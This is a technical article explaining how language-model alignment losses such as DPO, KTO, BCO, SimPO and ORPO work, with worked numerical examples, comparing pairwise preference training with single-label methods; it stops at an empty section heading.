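# Aligning Language Models Without Preference Pairs: Single-Sample Losses Compared with DPO

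## Preference pairs, single labels and the losses that use them

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers become more helpful, truthful and safe. Most methods learn from preference pairs, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers train the model on many thousands of these pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, is the best-known way of training on them directly. In the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) still calls pairs the dominant paradigm.

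Since 2024 several groups have proposed losses that train on one answer at a time. Each training record holds a prompt, a single answer, and either a good-or-bad label or a numerical score. These records are easier to collect than preference pairs, because users of a deployed product often press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but seldom compare two answers side by side. How well these single-sample losses can replace DPO depends on what the second answer contributes to training. The way a language model assigns probability partly affects that contribution.

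### Logits, softmax and log-likelihood

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(t \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ the tokens already written and $z_t$ the logit of token $t$. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If training lowers the logit of "yes" from 2 to 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so "no" and "maybe" both become more likely.

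The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers use the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.665, 0.5 and 0.9 has a log-likelihood of −0.41 − 0.69 − 0.11, or about −1.21. An answer of 200 tokens has a log-likelihood of about −21 even if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. Because length alone lowers the log-likelihood, some methods divide it by the number of tokens.

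Alignment methods mostly measure how much an answer's log-likelihood has changed during training. They compare the policy, the model being trained, with a reference model, a frozen copy from before alignment training. The log-ratio of an answer is the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's. If the reference model gives a three-token answer a log-likelihood of −1.81 and the policy gives it −1.21, the log-ratio is 0.60, and the policy produces that answer about 1.8 times as often as the reference model does. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the single-sample loss Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), call this quantity, up to a scaling factor, the implied reward.

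### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

The simplest way to change a model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers, and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of those answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts as the first step in building OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write the demonstrations and judge the model's output.

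The SFT loss has no term that penalizes bad answers, so training on good answers can also make bad ones more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from a set of dialogue pairs, and found that the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together. The model was learning to write dialogue in general, which made both kinds of answer more likely.

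Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgement in two further stages after SFT. The second stage trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking, on some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. To turn pairs into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

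$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves by shifting the rewards until the demonstrations averaged 0. The judgements are also noisy, since their labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons.

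In the third stage the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

that is, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence here is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself writes. It is zero when policy and reference agree and grows as they part. Without the penalty the policy could wander into strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a handful of high-scoring answers. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

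RLHF worked well for InstructGPT, but it needs a lot of memory. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, count four networks in memory during the last stage: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function that helps PPO. RLHF can also make a model worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that scores fell on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, which they call an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

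### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the RLHF objective with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the objective has a known formula, and rearranging it expresses the reward of an answer as β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

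$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss penalises the policy when $\rho_w - \rho_l$ is small or negative. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that some steps later the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. The difference multiplied by β is then 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because their difference is also 5.

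Each update raises the log-likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how badly the policy currently ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at the gap just described, and close to 1 when the policy strongly favours the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty acts only through the reference model and has no separate term in the loss.

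Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, all apply a function to the same difference of log-ratios and differ only in which function they use. That difference requires two answers to the same prompt, so none of the three losses can be computed when a prompt has only one.

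### Kinds of feedback data

The table gives an invented record of each kind for the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?"

| Kind of data | One record | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt; "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one." | Contractors who write answers, or a stronger model |
| Preference pair | The prompt; chosen: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one."; rejected: "Until it is done." | Paid raters, or a model acting as judge |
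| Single label | The prompt; "Until it is done."; bad | Users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or clicks |
| Single score | The prompt; "Until it is done."; 2 out of 5 | Raters, reward models or a model acting as judge |

Richemond and colleagues argue for single labels on economic grounds, because comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas users can rate single answers on a much larger scale. They add that comparing gets harder as models improve, because a rater must then choose between two strong answers. *ToolRec* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests queries to people on their own devices. The paper calls collecting pairs for the same input "highly impractical" and instead trains on clicks and non-clicks with a version of KTO. A non-click is weak evidence of a bad suggestion, so the method penalises it heavily only when the user signal and a separate measure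 of usefulness both indicate that the suggestion was bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) also builds on methods that learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on records that don't share a prompt.

Single labels can mix up differences in quality with differences in subject. Jung and colleagues imagine a model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up records will mostly be about writing and its thumbs-down records mostly about code, so the two sets differ in subject as well as in quality. Preference pairs avoid this problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

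Public datasets hold pairs or ratings, so much of the research on single-sample losses uses converted data rather than natural labels. To make pairs, researchers usually generate several answers to a prompt, score each one, and keep the highest and the lowest, as Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*. To turn scores into labels, Jung and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, labelling the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable, so *n* pairs became 2*n* examples. They admit that this is naive, and a rejected answer is not necessarily bad, since it was only judged worse than one other answer.

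*MAPES* (2026) trains on UltraFeedback pairs and also looks up the ratings behind them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. After initial filtering, 43,080 pairs remained in which the overall preference favoured the chosen answer. In 5,417 of them, about one in eight, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on any of the four values. Splitting such a pair gives opposite labels to two answers whose detailed ratings differ little, if at all.

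Some methods compare more than two answers at once. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Song classes as group-wise, the policy generates several answers to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO does not need chosen and rejected labels, but it is not a single-sample method because it needs other answers to the same prompt.

### What "preference-free" means

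A training method is preference-free if it needs no comparison between two answers. It still needs a label or a score, which usually reflects someone's judgement. A user who presses thumbs-down is expressing a preference in the everyday sense. The literature uses the word "preference" inconsistently. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), for example, describes records with separate good and bad labels as "unpaired preference data".

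The terms "reward-model-free" and "reference-free" are easy to confuse with training without preference pairs. A reward-model-free method trains no separate network to score answers. DPO is reward-model-free, but it trains on pairs. A reference-free method needs no frozen copy of the model, which saves memory. The best-known reference-free methods, SimPO and ORPO, also train on pairs.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, started from a mismatch in DPO. Training rewards a high log-ratio, but at the moment of writing an answer there is no reference model, only the policy's own probabilities. After DPO training, they found, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen answer with a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one. SimPO therefore replaces the log-ratio with the policy's log-likelihood divided by the length of the answer, and demands that the chosen answer win by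 a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Here $a_w$ is the chosen answer's average log-likelihood per token under the policy, and $a_l$ is the rejected answer's. Dividing by length is essential. When Meng and colleagues removed that step, the model drifted towards longer and worse answers.

ORPO combines alignment with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hong and colleagues keep the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer and add a small penalty based on the ratio of the chosen answer's odds to the rejected answer's. The odds of an answer are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its average probability per token (a geometric mean). If $p$ is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 0.25, their ratio is 16, and the penalty is 0.06. At equal odds, the penalty is 0.69. ORPO needs no separate SFT stage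 or reference model, but it does need a rejected answer to compute the penalty.

| Method | Needs comparisons | Needs a reference model | Needs a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Yes | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | No | No |
| KTO | No | Yes | No |

### The single-sample losses

The main losses that work without comparisons are these:

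- KTO measures each answer's log-ratio against a reference point that all the answers in a batch share.
- Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, trains a good-or-bad classifier whose logit is the implied reward.
- Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, fits numerical scores by squared error while learning a baseline for each prompt.
- Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO) estimates the ratio between the distributions of good and bad answers, and assumes no model of how people choose.
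- Relative Density Ratio Optimization (RDRO), which Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, swaps that ratio, which can grow without limit, for a bounded one.
- The method in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) can train when only good answers, or only bad ones, are available.
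- The bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, from Mao and colleagues, alters the target of ordinary fine-tuning so that the push on a token weakens as its probability moves away from the reference model's, in either direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed KTO on the reasoning that a weaker signal per example might be worth having if there were far more examples. Song argues in a survey, by contrast, that separate judgements of single answers lack the relational structure that fine-grained alignment needs. DPO uses the rejected answer to cancel the unknown prompt term and to help set the size of each update. A single-sample loss has to do both another way, and it is an open question whether the substitute harms answer quality, reasoning or stability more than the extra data help.

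## What the second answer in a pair does

The rejected answer in a DPO pair cancels the unknown prompt term, called the prompt normaliser, and helps set the size of each update. It also keeps differences between prompts out of the training signal.

### Cancelling the prompt normaliser

For a single prompt $x$, the quantity that RLHF maximises is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

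Rafailov and colleagues solve this in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$ moves the reward inside the fraction:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one over all answers. They sum instead to the prompt normaliser, $Z(x)$. Dividing each denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution:

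$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers and that β is 1:

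| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Ideal probability | Ideal log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −1.55 |

The fourth column sums to 1.73, which is $Z(x)$, and its logarithm is 0.55. Every log-ratio in the table equals the reward minus 0.55. In general, solving the formula for the reward gives

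$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

For a real model the last term is out of reach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them and over every other length. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from another:

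$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)$$

In the table, A and B differ by 1 in reward and by 1 in log-ratio. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss.

With only one answer, there is no second log-ratio to subtract, so β log Z(x) does not cancel. Richemond and colleagues treat this term as a value function, $V^*(x)$, so that β times the log-ratio should equal the reward minus $V^*(x)$. Answer B has a reward of 0, so a loss that omitted this term and fitted log-ratios directly to rewards would leave its probability at 0.30, although the ideal policy lowers it to 0.17. DRO learns an estimate of $V^*(x)$ as its baseline, whereas KTO in effect assumes one normaliser for the whole batch.

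Cancelling the normaliser does not change the ideal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt has no effect on it. But their proof concerns rewards for every possible answer, and a preference pair covers only two. In the table, A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, so DPO treats the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) alike. Yet the ideal policy raises the probability of A, the chosen answer in the first pair, and lowers the probability of B, the chosen answer in the second, because B is worse than what the reference model usually writes.

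*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this ambiguity. A model should imitate both answers if both are good and avoid both if both are bad, but the preference label is the same in either case. The paper adds the rating gap to the DPO loss. This gap is how many points higher the chosen answer scored than the rejected one. In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the paper's main method had a higher average win rate than both DPO and a method that used only ratings. The rating gap only partly resolves the ambiguity, since scores of 8 and 6 have the same gap as scores of 4 and 2.

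### Keeping the prompt out of the comparison

Those four scores also show how single labels can go wrong. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt score 8 and 6, the answers to a hard prompt score 4 and 2, and a developer labels everything above 5 as good.

| Prompt | Score | Single label | Place in its pair | Ideal log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | Good | Chosen | +0.57 |
| Easy | 6 | Good | Rejected | −1.43 |
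| Hard | 4 | Bad | Chosen | +0.57 |
| Hard | 2 | Bad | Rejected | −1.43 |

Single labels reward the worse answer to the easy prompt and penalise the better answer to the hard one, while pairs rank the answers to both prompts correctly. The last column shows β log Z(x), assuming that the scores are rewards, β is 1, and the reference model writes only these two answers to each prompt, each half the time. It is 7.43 for the easy prompt and 3.43 for the hard one. The labels should have used these values as thresholds, and no single threshold works for both prompts. Collecting more labels with the same threshold would repeat the error.

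In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) analyze the problem using the gradients. They call a loss pairwise if it depends on the difference between two scores, and pointwise if it has a separate term for each answer. Adding the same small amount to both scores leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but generally changes a pointwise one.

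If a chosen answer scores 3 and a rejected answer scores 1, the pair is already in the right order. The gradient of a simple pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$, pushes the chosen score up with a strength of 0.05 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.73, a net downward push of 0.68 on the two scores combined. The DPO loss, with β at 1, pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.12 each, so the net push is zero.

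Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to remove each prompt's average score, leaving less for difficult comparisons. They tested this on very small networks with 2,000 artificial pairs, adding a bias of 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. Without the bias, networks ranked answers equally well whichever loss they were trained with. With it, networks with three hidden units ranked answers more accurately when trained with pairwise losses. The difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared above four, where the network could remove the bias and still rank the answers.

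They found a similar pattern in language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to instructions, averaged 5.1 points higher for four pairwise losses than for four pointwise ones. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average difference on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.5 points. Every model was trained on data with both answers to each prompt, so these results show the effect of the loss's form, not of missing answers. KTO was not among the eight losses, and Cal-DPO, which was classed as pointwise, also contains a difference term.

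Pairs do not guarantee a correct ranking either. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies IPO, which in effect scores each answer by its average win rate against the answers in the dataset. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 90 per cent of the time. A beats both rivals, but if the three answers appear equally often, B has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.57 (counting an answer against itself as 0.5). If most of the sampled answers are B, A ranks first. The paper proves that this reversal cannot happen when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a fixed underlying score, but human preferences may not follow that model.

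### Slowing the updates

The simplest loss that uses both labels raises the log-likelihood of good answers and lowers that of bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. Given a post about a relationship, the trained model wrote "girl" and then repeated the word "when" until it reached the length limit.

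Mao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. For an answer of one token with probability π, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − π. As training raises the probability of a good token, this gradient shrinks towards zero, and so do the updates. But it grows as training lowers the probability of a bad token, from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.01. The updates against a bad token are therefore strongest when its probability is already close to zero and there is least reason to keep lowering it.

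The vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0, shows the acceleration. If "no" is a bad answer and the step size is 1, the first update lowers its logit by 0.755 and raises the other two, which cuts the probability of "no" from 0.245 to 0.076. The second update lowers the logit by more, 0.924. In a longer answer, this kind of update happens at every token.

The push on a logit never exceeds 1, so the gradient does not explode, but it never fades either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model drifts from its starting point at a steady speed for as long as training continues. They also saw the result in a language model trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. Its general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

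DPO uses the same two pushes but multiplies them by a weight. Writing the gap as $\rho_w - \rho_l$, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{gap})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the update of the naive loss. The factor in front of it shrinks as the gap widens. With β at 0.1, the factor is 0.50β when training starts, 0.27β at a gap of 10, 0.12β at 20 and 0.007β at 50. Mao and colleagues list the equivalent factor for other pairwise losses. In SLiC it stays at 1 until the gap reaches a set margin, then drops to 0. In IPO it falls linearly and turns negative beyond a target gap, so the update then narrows the gap.

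A loss can ease off a bad answer as its probability falls, even without a second answer for comparison. Zhang and colleagues delete the chosen answer from the DPO loss and keep the sigmoid, so the weight on the bad answer shrinks as its probability falls below that under the reference model. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the model then drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than if training simply pushed the bad answer's probability down. They also prove that this protection disappears as β approaches zero, because the weight becomes constant. DPO's weight depends on β in the same way, and β is hard to set when the two answers in a pair are almost the same.

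### Pairs that differ in one token

Solutions to mathematics problems vary less than answers to open questions, so many pairs in mathematical datasets contain two nearly identical answers. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the chosen and rejected answers differ in a single token, and the policy already gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. They report the log-likelihood gap as 1.2, using base-10 logarithms. In the natural logarithms that DPO uses, the gap is 2.77.

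If the reference model gave the two tokens equal probability, the gap between the log-ratios is also 2.77. With β at 0.1, the weight is then 0.43β, compared with 0.50β at the start of training. The weight has fallen by only about a seventh, even though the policy favours the correct token sixteen to one. If the reference model already preferred the correct token, the gap is smaller and the weight is even closer to its starting value.

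For the weight to fall to 0.12β, the gap must reach 20, which makes the correct token about 485 million times as probable as the wrong one. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.22 to its log-likelihood, whereas the wrong token's log-likelihood has no lower limit. Almost all of the remaining gap must therefore come from lowering the wrong token's probability, to about two in a billion.

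*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the curvature of the logarithm amplifies the effect of the rejected answer, which can come to dominate training. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports this pattern on reasoning data, where the implied reward of chosen answers stopped growing steadily late in DPO training while that of rejected answers fell sharply. In some runs the chosen answers also lose probability, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

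A larger β would slow the updates sooner. At β = 1, the weight in the one-token example is 0.06β. But two long answers with little text in common can reach a gap of 5 through small changes spread over many tokens, and at β = 1 their weight is below 0.01β. Training would nearly stop on those pairs before the policy had learned much. So no single β suits a dataset that mixes pairs of near-duplicates with pairs of very different answers.

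Driving a wrong token's probability towards zero does harm mainly because the effect spreads to other tokens. When both answers in a pair open with the same text, the upward and downward pushes on the shared tokens cancel exactly, because each token has the same preceding text in both answers. After the first difference the preceding text no longer matches, so the pushes on a step that appears in both answers do not cancel. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) call this gradient entanglement, where training against a wrong solution also suppresses steps that correct solutions need. They compared the updates from chosen and rejected answers on competition mathematics, film reviews and assistant dialogues, and found that the two opposed each other most strongly on mathematics, where the rejected answers also had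 consistently larger gradients.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes using DPO to train Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on four kinds of pairs of mathematical answers: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four improved the model's scores on mathematics of the same kind as the training problems. The paper attributes much of the signal to the quality of the reasoning and less to the correctness of the result. The improvement from incorrect-over-correct pairs suggests that some of the gain does not depend on preferring the answer with the right result.

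### Repairs and their cost

Developers have tried two main fixes for near-identical pairs. One is to add a term to the loss that keeps the likelihood of chosen answers high. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Smaug does this because DPO can lose accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. The other is to remove such pairs from the dataset.

Mao and colleagues accept that both repairs prevent collapse on mathematical data, but report that the repairs often do poorly on chat and question-answering benchmarks. Developers must also tune a weight for the added term. Dropping near-duplicates removes the pairs that show most precisely where a solution went wrong.

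Even on mathematics, the added term gives mixed results. Oh and colleagues compared DPO with two repaired versions of it. RPO adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, and DPOP is the loss used to train Smaug. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem and measured average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | DPO | RPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
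| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 47.9% | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.5% | 25.0% |

DPOP did better than DPO on one model and much worse on the other two. On Llama, it scored below the untrained model. RPO matched DPO on two models and did worse on Qwen3, except on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where it did better. Plain DPO did not collapse on any of the three models, so the failure that Mao and colleagues describe is a risk with particular data and settings. These tests used separately sampled solutions, which need not be near-duplicates.

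Oh and colleagues argue that a weight based on the current policy acts too late, because it shrinks only after a wrong solution has lost probability, and by then the useful steps that solution shares with correct ones may have lost probability too. Their method, Future Policy Approximation, estimates the future policy by extrapolating each logit's change since the reference model. It then weights each update by the probability that the estimated policy gives to the solution, so updates against a wrong solution shrink before it becomes rare. The method reached 51.8 per cent on Qwen3-4B-Base, against 47.9 for DPO, and its loss needs only a right-or-wrong label on each solution.

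## Replacing the rejected answer with a shared reference point: KTO and BCO

DPO compares the chosen answer's log-ratio with the rejected answer's. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) instead compare every answer's log-ratio with a shared reference point, which they compute from many answers. Training pushes the log-ratios of good answers above this point and those of bad answers below it.

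### From prospect theory to a loss

KTO takes its form from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and sensitivity to both declines with distance from the reference point. In the 1992 version of the theory, the value of an outcome $z$ is

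$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

The constants are medians from experiments, and individuals vary. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 100 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 60 dollars, but most people would accept far less to give it up. With $z_0$ at 0, the formula values the win at 57.5 and the loss at −129.5. The average, weighted by probability, is 20.1, the same value as a certain gain of about 30 dollars. (The full theory also distorts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

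Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced money with the log-ratio, and replaced the power curve with the logistic function σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves are steepest near the reference point. Farther away, the slope of the power curve for gains falls only from 0.88 at a distance of 1 to 0.55 at a distance of 50, whereas the slope of the logistic curve approaches zero. KTO therefore gives little weight to extreme examples because of the logistic curve, not because of prospect theory.

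With $\rho$ for the log-ratio of an answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. The value is subtracted from $\lambda_y$ only to keep the loss from going negative. β comes from the KL penalty of RLHF in DPO, whereas in KTO it sets how quickly the value levels off, though in practice it has a similar effect on how far the policy drifts from the reference model.

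The two weights replace the loss-aversion constant of 2.25. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion at all. When a dataset holds $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

With one good answer for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ lies between 10 and 15. The rule gives good answers as a group at least as much weight as bad ones, whereas people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the rule by trial and suggest that it works because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they expect the opposite weighting to work better.

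### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a wider family, human-aware losses, to which both KTO and DPO belong. A loss qualifies if it scores each answer by a function of

$$\rho(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\big[\rho(x,y')\big]$$

that never decreases, up to constant weights and scaling. $Q$ is the distribution of answers that supplies the reference point. In DPO, $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer. In KTO, $Q$ is the policy itself, on the assumption that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. KTO's $z_0$ is therefore the KL divergence from the reference model.

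The definition excludes some methods. If the policy and the reference model are identical, every log-ratio is 0, so a human-aware loss must have the same value no matter which model they are. The original SLiC fails this test because it compares raw log-likelihoods and adds a language-modelling term. Conditional SFT, which trains on answers prefixed with a marker for good or bad, also fails.

To test whether it matters that a loss is human-aware, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with two human-aware losses and two other methods. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with the answers that SFT would have used as targets. The human-aware losses did as well as the other methods or better at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion, alignment added almost nothing to SFT. Four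 methods are too few to show that being human-aware caused the difference.

One of the human-aware methods in that test was a simplified PPO trained on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, although its rewards carried no more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This result led Ethayarajh and colleagues to design KTO for binary labels.

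Liu and colleagues later added probability distortion, the part of prospect theory that KTO omits. Their "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO regularly update the reference model to match a recent policy and limit how far each token's probability ratio can move. On instruction-following, models trained on fresh answers from the policy had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of models trained on a fixed dataset. The humanline versions closed that gap using the fixed dataset. For the method to work, the reference model must already give the dataset's answers fairly high probability.

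### Estimating the reference point

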